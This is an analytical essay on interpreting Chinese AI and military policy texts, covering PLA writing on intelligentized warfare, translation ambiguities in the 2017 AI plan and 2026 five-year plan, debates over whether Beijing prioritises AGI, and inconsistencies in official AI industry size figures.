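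The PLA itself has doubts about the quality of this writing. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes regulations on military theory that took effect on 1 March 2026. The regulations are meant to tie research to problems that units report from training and operations, and to have experts, peers and likely users judge the results together. Writers in *PLA Daily* have recently discussed the new rules and complained of researchers who set their own agendas and exaggerate their findings. Older articles on intelligentized warfare may therefore be work that nobody in command asked for.

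### Is the 2020 textbook doctrine?

In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* decisively changed PLA doctrine. In his reading, the National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict, and so made AI, autonomy and big data part of China's strategic outlook. He calls the book a roadmap for the PLA's transformation and thinks American and Japanese defence planners should prepare accordingly.

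Part of this is well supported. The editors say in a postscript that they revised the book partly to keep up with a shift in warfare from informatization to intelligentization. Most chapters on individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. The university also trains commanders ranked senior colonel and above, so its textbooks reach the people who will run the PLA.

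But the changes were modest. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University compared the book with its 2017 predecessor and didn't find a fundamental rethinking of strategy. The newer book has 452 pages, ten more than the earlier one, and one new chapter, on logistics. A new passage on the character of war describes intelligentized features as "becoming steadily more apparent" in "informationized local wars". The book therefore still categorizes war as informationized and treats intelligentization as a growing tendency within it. Wuthnow classed the book as doctrinal teaching material rather than doctrine.

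He also thought the authors had probably seen the unpublished strategic guidelines. The postscript gives the adoption of new guidelines as one reason for the revision. A change between editions may therefore reflect a decision that outsiders can't read directly, so the book is more valuable than an ordinary textbook, and comparing its editions is more useful than relying on any single quotation. Quotations from the English version need particular care because the China Aerospace Studies Institute produced it with an automated translation engine.

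Part of the disagreement comes from the English word "doctrine". According to Finkelstein, the PLA has no single term for it and speaks instead of operations regulations, laws and methods. The textbook comes close to doctrine if the word means whatever an army teaches its senior officers. If it means official instructions on how to fight, the relevant text is the 2020 *Guidelines*, and public accounts of them give Mayer only limited support. A *PLA Daily* commentary presented them as a new understanding of informatized warfare. A general at the Academy of Military Sciences did mention intelligent warfare, but as something whose development the PLA would accelerate.

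"Codifies" is therefore too strong. To show that the PLA had codified intelligentized warfare, Mayer would need something like an operations regulation or a training standard that required units to fight that way. The textbook is better evidence for the smaller claim that by 2020 the PLA was telling its future generals to expect AI to matter increasingly.

### Two articles in PLA Daily

The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's heavy emphasis on air war with stealth aircraft, drones and other advanced weapons. The article's next paragraph explained that the text, by a military author named Chai Shan, had appeared in September 2025 in *Liberation Army News*, another English name for *PLA Daily*. That newspaper has circulated publicly since 1987. "Internal" suggests a restricted report in which officers spoke frankly among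 themselves, but Chai was writing for a public audience that included foreign intelligence services.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force and translated the article, credited it with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". That description holds because the newspaper's editors check articles against Party and military positions. Chai's forecast was therefore acceptable in September 2025, but the Central Military Commission had not necessarily adopted it, since editors can approve two authors who disagree with each other. We would need further evidence, such as orders for aircraft or changes in pilots' training, to conclude that the whole PLA emphasised what Chai forecast.

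The Washington Times also turned statements about air war in general into statements about China. It reported that China's forces were already moving towards "distributed aerial combat", and that the development of the PLA's new form of air war was "fast and ferocious". None of the words it quoted from Chai mention China or the PLA, which appear only in the reporter's own sentences. Chai's list of new kinds of warfare includes "mosaic warfare", an idea from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He may have been describing what he expected every advanced air force to do, including the American one.

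An earlier *PLA Daily* essay is a test case for how much an author's rank can prove. On 21 January 2025 Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the National Defense University, published a full page on AGI, using the English abbreviation to avoid an ambiguity in the Chinese term. The essay's English translator argued that when someone with Hu's background writes about AGI in *PLA Daily*, "it is not futurism". The translator pointed out that Hu had held the rank of major general and had designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and that Xi had personally signed an order honouring him.

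Hu's record shows that he understands military computing and that the PLA respects him. But the translator's inference holds only if Hu was also reporting on something the PLA was planning or building, and the essay contains no sign of that. Rong and Hu build each of its five sections around a question, such as whether AGI will make war disappear or become the ultimate deterrent. They discuss Plato's cave and the historian Yuval Noah Harari but name no Chinese programme. The editor's afterword begins with a saying by the futurist Roy Amara. Rong and Hu also credit Cornell University with a wargame study that came from Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions. Press coverage often made the same mistake, so on that point, at least, they seem to have relied on the news rather than on privileged information.

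The translator also drew a narrower conclusion, that people inside PLA institutions were treating AGI as a profoundly abnormal technology by January 2025. The essay alone is enough evidence for that. Mayer, citing a single Chinese article, writes that the PLA treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma. The essay is a counterexample, whether or not Rong and Hu have authority over policy, because they ask whether anyone can properly hand life-and-death decisions to machines and insist that AI remain under human control.

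Repeated discussion of an idea is a better sign of its standing than the rank of one author. The translator found no visible follow-up to the AGI essay in later PLA writing. By contrast, Tang notes that *PLA Daily* discussed "dissipative warfare" in 2023, 2025 and March 2026. This concept aims to throw an enemy's system into disorder rather than wear down its supplies. The repeated coverage makes it more likely that the concept has backing higher up, though only a text from the Commission would confirm it.

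### Questions to ask of any text

- Which body issued it, and can that body decide the matter in question?
- Is it an order, a plan, a textbook or one person's argument?
- Who was supposed to read it, and what did its drafters stand to gain?
- Which parts are new, and which did the authors carry over from an earlier text?
- Has a higher body taken up the idea since, or have other writers only repeated the wording?
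- Does the passage describe China's own forces, foreign forces or war in general?

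## Translating the terms that carry the claim

Most foreign readers know Chinese AI policy through English translations. Chinese has no articles and its verbs don't mark tense, so translators have to add both. They also have to choose a word when a Chinese term covers two English ones. These choices usually make little difference, but in a few places they change what a text seems to prove about China's aims or achievements.

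### The goal for 2030

The State Council's best-known goal for 2030 is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become world main AI innovation centre". DigiChina translated this as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", and the wording spread. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in a database of national policies, puts "primary" in quotation marks, as if the State Council had written it in English.

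Other writers chose stronger words. The basic-income network BIEN (2017) used "premier", as did *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in the Chinese trade magazine 中国经贸聚焦. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policies, described the goal as becoming the "unquestioned world leader".

Chinese state outlets used more modest wording. The State Council's English notice used "a global innovation center". *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (Zhang, 2017), published in the state-run *China Daily*, used "an innovation center". The two pieces came out within an hour of each other, so they may share a source. State outlets also had some reason to sound unthreatening in English.

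The Chinese text is a better guide. 主要 can mean either "main" or "major", and the State Council's plan uses it both ways. In the goals for 2025, AI is to become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which DigiChina translates as "the main driving force". The plan's opening part refers to 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. The second use is closer to the 2030 goal, 世界主要人工智能创新中心 (literally "world main AI innovation center"), because 世界主要 comes before the noun in both phrases.

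"A major AI innovation centre" and "the primary AI innovation centre" are therefore both defensible readings. "Premier" is harder to defend because it means first in rank, and the State Council wrote 第一 where it meant "first", as in its expectation that data and knowledge would become the "first factor" (第一要素) in economic growth. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) published another translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), by Flora Sapio and two colleagues. It has the phrase "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world", which is awkward English but keeps some of the ambiguity.

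China could become "a major" centre with the United States still ahead, but it can become "the primary" centre only if the United States comes second. The other goals for 2030 are ambitious on either reading, since they include AI theory, technology and applications at a "world-leading" level. But the Chinese sentence qualifies this with 总体 ("on the whole"), which both DigiChina and FLIA left out. "World-leading" (世界领先) also doesn't have to mean ahead of everyone. The State Council used the same words in 2017 to describe China's existing speech and image recognition.

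Nothing in the Chinese supports "unquestioned", though the word does appear in American policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa quotes the US AI Action Plan's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

### Safety, security and "robot alienation"

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (avoiding accidental harm) and security (protection against enemies, thieves or spies). One section of the 2017 plan is headed 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, literally "establish AI safety/security supervision and evaluation system". DigiChina's translators chose "security" for the heading and the rest of the section.

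In August 2017 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected to this choice in a comment on the online forum LessWrong, below a link to the commentary by Creemers and colleagues. Dai thought the translators should have picked the English word that suited each context. In Dai's retranslation of the section, the State Council wanted "an AI safety supervision and evaluation system" and "AI safety certification". Dai kept "national security" and "cybersecurity", where the meaning is clear.

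If a translator uses "security" throughout, the section looks like a plan for guarding state secrets and computer systems. If the translator uses "safety", a reader could cite the section as evidence that China's cabinet was worried about accidents and uncontrolled AI in 2017. The contents partly support both readings. The section opens with national security and secrecy, then turns to AI's effects on jobs and social ethics. Later it calls for ways to test AI systems for risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produced a result). Those tests are close to what AI safety researchers work on, so "safety" is the better word there. In the heading, "safety" makes the section sound more like a safety policy than it is.

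DigiChina wasn't consistent, either. It translated 安全监管 as "security supervision" in this heading but as "safety supervision" in a sentence on international cooperation, so anyone searching the English text for "safety" would miss the heading. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), an article on Chinese terms for AI agents, translates 安全 in Xi's demand for 安全 AI as "safe/secure", which is clumsy but keeps both meanings.

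Officials sometimes use a less ambiguous term than 安全. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* points out that Beijing's city government called in 2023 for more work on 人类意图对齐 ("human intent alignment"), research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. That phrase is better evidence of official interest in AI safety than any use of 安全 alone.

In the sentence on international cooperation, the State Council used a stranger phrase, calling for research on shared problems such as 机器人异化, which DigiChina and FLIA both translated as "robot alienation". When another LessWrong user asked what this meant, Dai explained that the characters 异化 literally mean "different" and "transform", and that Chinese writers typically use the word for Marx's theory of alienation. Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values", but found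 few uses of the phrase outside the plan in an online search. A friend of the other user thought the phrase referred to people losing their jobs to robots.

Dai's reading would mean that China's State Council named one of the main worries of AI safety research in 2017, while the friend's would make the phrase an ordinary concern about employment. The context slightly favours Dai, because the State Council deals with job losses in a separate section on training and puts this phrase next to safety supervision. Marx's usage fits both readings, since he used "alienation" for workers estranged from their work and also for products that come to dominate the people who made them. The State Council didn't define the phrase, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

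### Targets in the wrong tense

Chinese writers show time through dates and context, or with particles such as 了, which marks a completed action. Official documents often omit 了. In the plan's opening assessment, the State Council writes that China 取得重要进展 ("achieve important progress") in AI, which is a claim about what China had done by 2017. In the goals for 2020, it uses the same phrase to set a target for a new generation of AI theory and technology. Only the date above the phrase distinguishes the target from the claim.

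DigiChina translated both correctly, with "has achieved" for the claim and "will have achieved" for the target. FLIA's translation put the target in the past tense, so that AI theory and technology "made important progress". It also used "has become" for another 2020 goal, that the AI industry would be a new source of growth. DigiChina made a similar mistake with a goal for 2025, where the building of an intelligent society "has made positive progress". Anyone who quoted these lines without the date would present a goal as an achievement.

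The State Council began many items in its lists of research topics with 研究, "to research", as an instruction to scientists. In several places, FLIA's translators wrote "This paper studies", as if someone had already done the work and written it up.

Translators can also turn an achievement into a plan. In the opening assessment, the State Council claims that China's fast-growing technical capabilities, combined with its data, demand and open market, already give it a unique advantage. FLIA translated this as a statement about the present. DigiChina began the sentence with "Accelerate the accumulation of technological capabilities and massive data resources", which turned part of the claim into an instruction to officials.

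Even correct English can mislead, because "will" can express a plan or a prediction. This ambiguity helped Eric Schmidt present the State Council's goals as a forecast. The Beijing Municipal Government wrote on an English page about its own AI plan that the city's AI industry "will have moved into a new development stage by 2025". Now that 2025 has passed, readers can easily take such a sentence as a record of what happened. "Is to" would be safer, as in "by 2025 the industry is to enter a new stage", because it can't be mistaken for a forecast or a report.

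### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The most disputed term in these documents is 通用人工智能, literally "general-use artificial intelligence". It can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is human-level AI, or general-purpose AI, which is useful for many different tasks, as chatbots already are. American arguments for racing China to AGI usually assume that Beijing wants AGI too, so those arguments depend heavily on which meaning Chinese leaders intend. Three central texts use the term.

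| Date | Text | Chinese | Literal gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | data-driven general-use AI mathematical models and theory |
| April 2023 | Summary of a Politburo meeting | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | must attach importance to general-use AI development |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | explore general-use AI development paths |

In the 2017 plan, the term occurs once, at the end of a list of research topics on big data. DigiChina translated the phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which hides any link to AGI and turns "mathematical" into "data". FLIA's translation has "general artificial intelligence mathematical model". Because 通用 could describe either the AI or the models, the topic could be mathematical models of general AI or general mathematical models for any kind of AI. Elsewhere in the plan, 通用 describes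 chips, software and standards and means "general-purpose" or "common", so AGI is the less likely reading here.

Specialists at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, disagree about whether the Chinese term sometimes translated as "general purpose AI" means the same as "AGI". In a note to CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with a leading Chinese AI scientist, the translators say they chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers "are usually referring to a broadly capable form of AI". They thought "AGI" implied something that resembles human cognition. But CSET's William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably". Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

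The word's history also supports Hannas and Chang's reading. They report that the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. But officials can borrow a scientific term and use it more loosely, so its origin doesn't show what the Politburo meant in 2023.

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Party leaders, called for attention to 通用人工智能, support for innovation and precautions against risk. Heide identifies this as the first Politburo summary to promote such systems, and translates the term as "general artificial intelligence", which falls between the other two translations.

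ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 debate between a fictional Believer and Skeptic, presents both readings. The Believer argues that the Politburo must have considered human-level AI because everyone was discussing AGI in the spring of 2023. The Skeptic replies that Politburo members may have had chatbots in mind, and cites a *People's Daily* article that explained the statement a couple of months later. The article contrasted general AI with "specialized AI", which does only one kind of task. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, also takes the article as evidence that the Politburo meant something more ordinary than AGI.

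But the passage Chan quotes also calls general AI 强人工智能, "strong AI", a common synonym for AGI, and describes a system that can apply what it has learned to new problems "like a human" (像人一样). The state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide quotes, included autonomy and creativity in its definition. Both newspapers therefore described something more ambitious than a tool with many uses. Neither is evidence that the leadership expected it soon, and according to the Skeptic, the *People's Daily* article placed general AI in its "early stages".

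The wording of the March 2026 five-year plan is just as open to interpretation. After encouraging innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies, the government calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo translated the term as "artificial general intelligence" and Johanna Costigan as "general-purpose AI". On LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* used the first translation. The poster replied "Certainly changes things" when a commenter pointed to an article arguing for the second.

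The verb used with 通用人工智能 may matter more than how the term is translated. Chorzempa notes that the plan mentions AI 52 times and repeatedly calls on officials to "accelerate" its development and use. For 通用人工智能, the government asks them only to "explore". Costigan adds that the government's work report for 2026 didn't mention the term, so it was important enough for a five-year plan but not for the one-year programme. Even if the right translation is "AGI", this is a modest commitment. Still, the LessWrong poster later argued that the five-year plan would commit state resources in a way the 2017 plan had not, because promotions for provincial leaders usually depend on the priorities in five-year plans.

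### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Jamestown argues that AGI grew from an implicit aim in 2017 into a "top-priority project". In its account, the State Council included AGI research in the 2017 plan, Xi called for frontier breakthroughs in 2018, local governments began AGI projects in 2020, and the AI+ policy of August 2025 made AGI part of the country's long-term modernization. Jamestown accepts that Beijing also wants AI to be widely used in everyday life, and argues that the leadership sees frontier research and practical applications as supporting each other.

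Jamestown's account of the early history contradicts itself. It quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan to show that the Party's idea of the AI frontier "has always encompassed AGI models", but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term by name. The quotation is accurate, so the later statement is wrong. This weakens Jamestown's argument, which depends on a change from not using the term to using it openly. If one line in a list of research topics counts as official use, the change is smaller than Jamestown suggests. Otherwise, the line can't show that AGI was a core aim from the start.

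Jamestown also reads AGI into related terms. It cites the 2017 plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). In machine learning, generalization means performing well on examples outside the training data, which engineers want from a face-recognition system as much as from AGI. In June 2025, the industry ministry contrasted 通用大模型 ("general large models") with models built for particular industries, so 通用 there most naturally means "general-purpose". Jamestown took the ministry's discussion of these models to show that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy.

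Jamestown infers references to AGI where leaders didn't use the term. It describes Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025 as "a tacit endorsement of AGI". Chan cites the same speech, which doesn't mention AGI, as evidence that Xi isn't focused on it. If Xi's silence counts as support for AGI, it is hard to see what omission would count against it. Jamestown's reading of the AI+ policy has the same problem. CSET's translators summarise the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* as encouraging faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry, with research on various paths. Neither Chan nor Transformer finds a direct reference to AGI in it, but Jamestown argues that the State Council had "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

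In 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty. Wu can't speak for the government, but Jamestown presents his statement as a sign of what the "Party-state" believes. The statement shows what Alibaba wants to build, or wants investors to think it will build.

### The evidence from institutions and local programmes

Jamestown's best evidence doesn't depend on translation. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The institute, directed by Song-Chun Zhu, the scientist in CSET's interview, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities. Calling it an institute for "general-purpose AI" wouldn't change that research. CSET's translator's note also doesn't fit Zhu's views well. It separates the Chinese term from AI that resembles human cognition, but according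 to CSET's own summary of the interview, Zhu wants China to try modelling human cognition as one route to general AI.

Local policy also helps to interpret the 2026 five-year plan. In 2023, Beijing's city government called for 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths" to general AI, through brain-inspired systems and "embodied" ones, which act through a body such as a robot's. The five-year plan uses almost the same wording, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Chinese companies already offered chatbots with many uses by 2026, so officials had little reason to explore paths to general-purpose AI in that sense. The 2026 text therefore more likely refers to AGI, or at least to something well beyond current systems.

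Jamestown also notes that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024, and that in April 2025 Shanghai named brain-inspired and embodied intelligence among the subfields of its AGI programme. A CSET study of Wuhan describes the city's "AGI initiatives", which expose AI to real-world problems to develop general AI. If that is the method, the same project could count as both application and AGI research.

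Some of the local evidence is weaker. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions with "general AI" in their names, but these were contests for AI applications, and provinces had previously relabelled older projects to suit national policy. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the industry ministry's AGI funding round aimed at data centres with just 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Chan found Beijing's 2023 measures hard to distinguish from ordinary AI policy.

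The institutions show that Chinese public bodies are paying for AGI research. To show that AGI is a top national priority, Jamestown would also need to compare AGI research with everything else the government funds.

Chan looked instead for signs of a race. He argued in February 2026 that if Beijing were racing to build AGI, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, take central control of companies' data centres and stop them from giving away their best models. He saw none of this. Beijing's position on giving away models may be changing. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models, but Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

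Chan's signs would reveal the kind of crash programme some Americans fear. They would probably miss a slower effort like BIGAI's, which needs neither secrecy nor huge amounts of computing power. Jamestown and Chan could therefore both be partly right. Chinese governments may support AGI as long-term research while most of their AI policy concerns applications, but that would fall well short of making AGI "central".

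### How to check a translation

NEDO, a Japanese government agency for energy and industrial technology, opened its provisional translation of the State Council's 2017 AI plan by warning readers to consult the Chinese original before quoting the text or using it for important decisions.

1. **Return to the Chinese.** Find the full sentence and the heading above it. The heading may contain the date that makes the sentence a target.
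2. **Compare two translations.** A difference between them often points to an ambiguity or a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence, since DigiChina and FLIA both left out "on the whole".
3. **Check how the same author uses the term elsewhere.** The State Council's other uses of 主要 show that "a major" is possible. For 通用人工智能, look for a definition or the English letters "AGI", which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used when he said what his company was aiming for.
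4. **Report the ambiguity.** Give the Chinese term and both readings, then say which is more likely and why.

DigiChina's *Lexicon* is a good model for the third step. It found that Chinese writers use two terms for "AI agent": 代理, which suggests someone acting on another's behalf, and 智能体, "intelligent entity". A government think tank sometimes added the English word "AGENT" after 智能体, which makes the intended meaning clear.

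Machine translation makes the first two steps much easier. Someone who doesn't know Chinese can now find the sentence behind a quotation in minutes and compare several versions of it. That would be enough to discover that the State Council never wrote "unquestioned". But a program asked only for a translation usually gives one fluent sentence, without showing that another article, tense or sense was possible. One commenter on the LessWrong post about the five-year plan was reluctant to conclude that China meant AGI "based solely on a machine translation".

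Asking a language model for every plausible reading of a term, with reasons, can reveal an ambiguity that a single fluent translation hides. But neither a model nor a human translator can recover a definition that the drafters never wrote. The officials behind the 2026 plan may not have agreed on a definition of 通用人工智能, and the projects they go on to fund will be better evidence of what they meant.

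## Telling targets from achievements

Even a perfectly translated Chinese plan mixes descriptions of the present with orders and hopes for the future. Most statements in the State Council's 2017 plan fall into four kinds, and each kind needs a different check.

| Kind of statement | Example from the 2017 plan | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of present strength | China leads the world in voice and visual recognition | Compare it with tests and products from 2017 |
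| Admission of weakness | China lacks major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips | Compare it with 2017, then see whether officials still say it |
| Task | Researchers are to seek breakthroughs in unsupervised learning | Look for a budget, a laboratory or a contract |
| Dated target | The core AI industry is to exceed 400 billion yuan by 2025 | Wait for the date, then ask who measured the result and how |

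Some claims of strength are easier to check than others. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council wrote that China ranked second in papers and patents, which anyone could have verified in 2017. It also wrote that China was "initially possessing the capability for leapfrog development" in fields such as swarm intelligence. That claim is also in the present tense, but it deserves much less weight because nobody could have tested it.

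Besides algorithms and chips, the State Council admitted weaknesses in key equipment, materials, components, software and interfaces. It also said that Chinese institutes and companies had not built product ecosystems or supply chains with international influence, and that the supply of top talent fell far short of demand.

Comparing a claimed achievement with a later target can expose a weak claim. Five months after the State Council claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition, the industry ministry issued its action plan for 2018 to 2020. One of its targets, in DigiChina's translation, was for image-recognition, voice and translation products to reach "an internationally advanced level" by 2020. If China already led the world in voice and visual recognition, its products in those fields should already have reached that level. The State Council may have meant laboratory technology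 and the ministry commercial products, but then the claimed lead was narrower than it looked.

Most foreign quotations come from the targets with deadlines, as Eric Schmidt's did in 2017. Quoted alone, the goal of world-leading AI by 2030 doesn't show how advanced China was when the goal was set, and an audience can easily suppose that it was nearly there. But the plan also aimed for China's AI industry to enter the international "first echelon" by 2020, so in the State Council's view it wasn't there in 2017. Quoting only the admitted weaknesses would also mislead, because it would leave out China's strength in research papers and recognition software. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), an assessment by the American security company Recorded Future, gives a fuller picture by presenting the 2030 goals together with the admitted weaknesses, and adds that China still faces those weaknesses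 "to some extent".

Later officials have admitted weaknesses less directly, by assigning tasks. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said in December 2026 that the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in "high-end chips and underlying algorithms". The State Council had listed both as weaknesses nine years earlier, and the continued push suggests that officials still see them that way.

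### The targets for 2020

The ministry's action plan should be easier to check than the State Council's, because it contains dozens of numbers.

| Field | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in complex moving scenes | Detection above 97 percent, correct identification above 90 percent |
| Chinese speech recognition | 96 percent accuracy on average, over 92 percent from five metres away |
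| Translation between Chinese and English | Accuracy above 85 percent |
| Medical imaging | Over 95 percent of common diseases detected, with under 1 percent false negatives |
| AI chips for data centres | 128 trillion calculations a second (128 TFLOPS), and over 1 TFLOPS per watt |
| Digital workshops | Operating costs down by 20 percent |

Many of these numbers are less exact than they look. The accuracy of speech recognition depends on who is speaking and how noisy the room is, and the ministry didn't specify a test. It asked for standard test data and an independent testing platform, but those were due by 2020, the same year as the results they were supposed to measure. The target for medical imaging is harder to interpret. A system could detect the required 95 percent of cases and miss the other 5 percent, which is five times the permitted rate of false negatives. The two numbers are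 consistent only if they measure different things, and the ministry didn't explain what each one measures.

The chip target is clearer because manufacturers publish specifications. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in August 2019 and rated it at 256 TFLOPS, with a maximum power draw of 310 watts. The rated speed was twice the ministry's target, but the efficiency, about 0.83 TFLOPS per watt, fell short. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the chip, so a Chinese company could exceed the speed target while China still depended on others for production.

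There seems to be no official assessment of whether China met the rest of the 2020 indicators. To find out, a reader would have to reconstruct the test for each one, which is no longer possible for most of them.

The State Council's target for 2020 was a core AI industry of over 150 billion yuan. China probably reached it. In June 2022 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, put the core industry at over 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). If the industry had grown by 40 percent a year from the end of 2020, the fastest rate in any later official annual figure, it would have started at about 240 billion yuan. Slower growth would mean a higher figure for 2020.

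But in February 2023 Global Times reported, citing the ministry, that the AI sector had grown by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022. At the time, the ministry put the core industry at about 500 billion yuan, so an eightfold rise would mean it was just over 60 billion in 2019. To reach 240 billion in 2020, the industry would have had to almost quadruple in a year. It seems at least as likely that the ministry changed what it counted.

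One reason to suspect such a change is that the ministry told officials in the action plan to set up a statistics system for the AI industry. The government apparently had no settled way to measure the industry when the State Council chose its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

### Passing the 2030 target in 2025

China met its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan about three years early, according to the official figure Xiao gave in 2022. Xinhua reported in February 2023 that the core industry had passed 500 billion yuan.

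Most of the more recent figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Its annual report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), put the core industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 percent, and forecast over 1.2 trillion for 2025. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reported CAICT's later estimate, which confirmed the 1.2 trillion and put growth at 40 percent. If CAICT is right, China passed its 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early.

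The number has since lost some of its qualifications. At a press conference in October 2026, Wei Wei said that the core industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion in 2025 "by estimate" (根据测算), according to Chen Lin's *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元* (2026, in Chinese). Six weeks later, Xinhua reported from another of Wei's appearances that the industry "has surpassed" 1.2 trillion, without the year or the word "estimate". This was almost certainly the 2025 figure again, because the same sentence gives a count of AI companies that CAICT had dated to June, but a reader would naturally take it as a new figure for 2026.

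Other organizations have published quite different totals for 2024. *Xinmin Weekly*, a Shanghai magazine, gave nearly 600 billion yuan in March 2025 and named no source. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) gave over 700 billion, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025), as did the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), according to Global Times' *What does China's $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), the city's own publicity, valued its core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan, half of the national total, which implies nearly 700 billion nationwide.

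| Period | Core AI industry (yuan) | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | over 400 billion | Industry minister |
| February 2023 | over 500 billion | Industry ministry official |
| 2023 | 578.4 billion | A report released in June 2024 |
| 2024 | nearly 600 billion | *Xinmin Weekly* |
| 2024 | over 700 billion | CNNIC and CCID |
| 2024 | over 900 billion | CAICT |
| 2025 | over 1.2 trillion | CAICT |

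These figures look like two separate series. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) gives the 2023 figure and puts that year's growth at 13.9 percent. That implies about 508 billion yuan for 2022, which matches the figure the ministry was giving in February 2023. Adding 24 percent to the 2023 figure gives about 717 billion for 2024, close to the totals from CNNIC, CCID and Beijing. CAICT's 900 billion belongs to a larger count. If the industry grew by 24 percent to reach it, the 2023 total must have been about 730 billion, some 150 billion more than the published figure.

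The definition seems to have changed, or at least a broader one replaced a narrower one in official speeches. The smaller series also has problems, since CNNIC and CCID both reported growth of over 20 percent for several years in a row, which can't be true if the industry grew by 13.9 percent in 2023.

### What "core" includes

According to TechNode (2025), applications accounted for 566.5 billion yuan, or 62 percent, of CAICT's total for 2024. AI smartphones, computers and connected vehicles drove their growth. Infrastructure, meaning the underlying computing hardware, accounted for 309.9 billion. Models and frameworks, which most people would think of as AI, accounted for 31.5 billion, or less than 4 percent.

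The State Council set separate targets for the core industry and for related industries, but didn't define the boundary between them. A car with a driving assistant could reasonably go in either. Counting it as core may be legitimate, since the 2017 plan lists smart vehicles and smart devices among the new AI industries to develop. But including such products makes the core total easy to inflate. When a phone maker adds an AI assistant to a model that people would have bought anyway, the phone's sales may start to count toward the core total. TechNode describes CAICT's figures as revenue, and revenue totals can also include the same chip twice, once when a data centre buys it and again when a customer rents it.

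We can test how much this matters by counting only infrastructure and models, which came to about 341 billion yuan in 2024. This count is too strict, because leaving out applications excludes plenty of genuine AI software along with the phones and cars. Applying the growth rates that China Daily reported for each segment gives about 584 billion in 2025. So even on this count, China met its 2025 target of 400 billion, but it is still well short of the 1 trillion it set for 2030.

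The same growth rates give a total of about 1.27 trillion for 2025, so CAICT probably used one definition for both years. The 40 percent growth in 2025 is therefore hard to attribute to relabelling, but about half of the increase came from infrastructure. Companies were buying a lot of computing hardware, which is a different achievement from using AI.

It also matters that CAICT, which does the counting, answers to the ministry responsible for the industry's growth. CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and the other setting out which companies belong to it. China Daily says they are meant to provide a unified basis for statistics, but they came after the 2025 deadline had passed. *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元* (Sun, 2025) reports that as late as September 2025, CAICT was still calling systematic measurement of the industry important groundwork.

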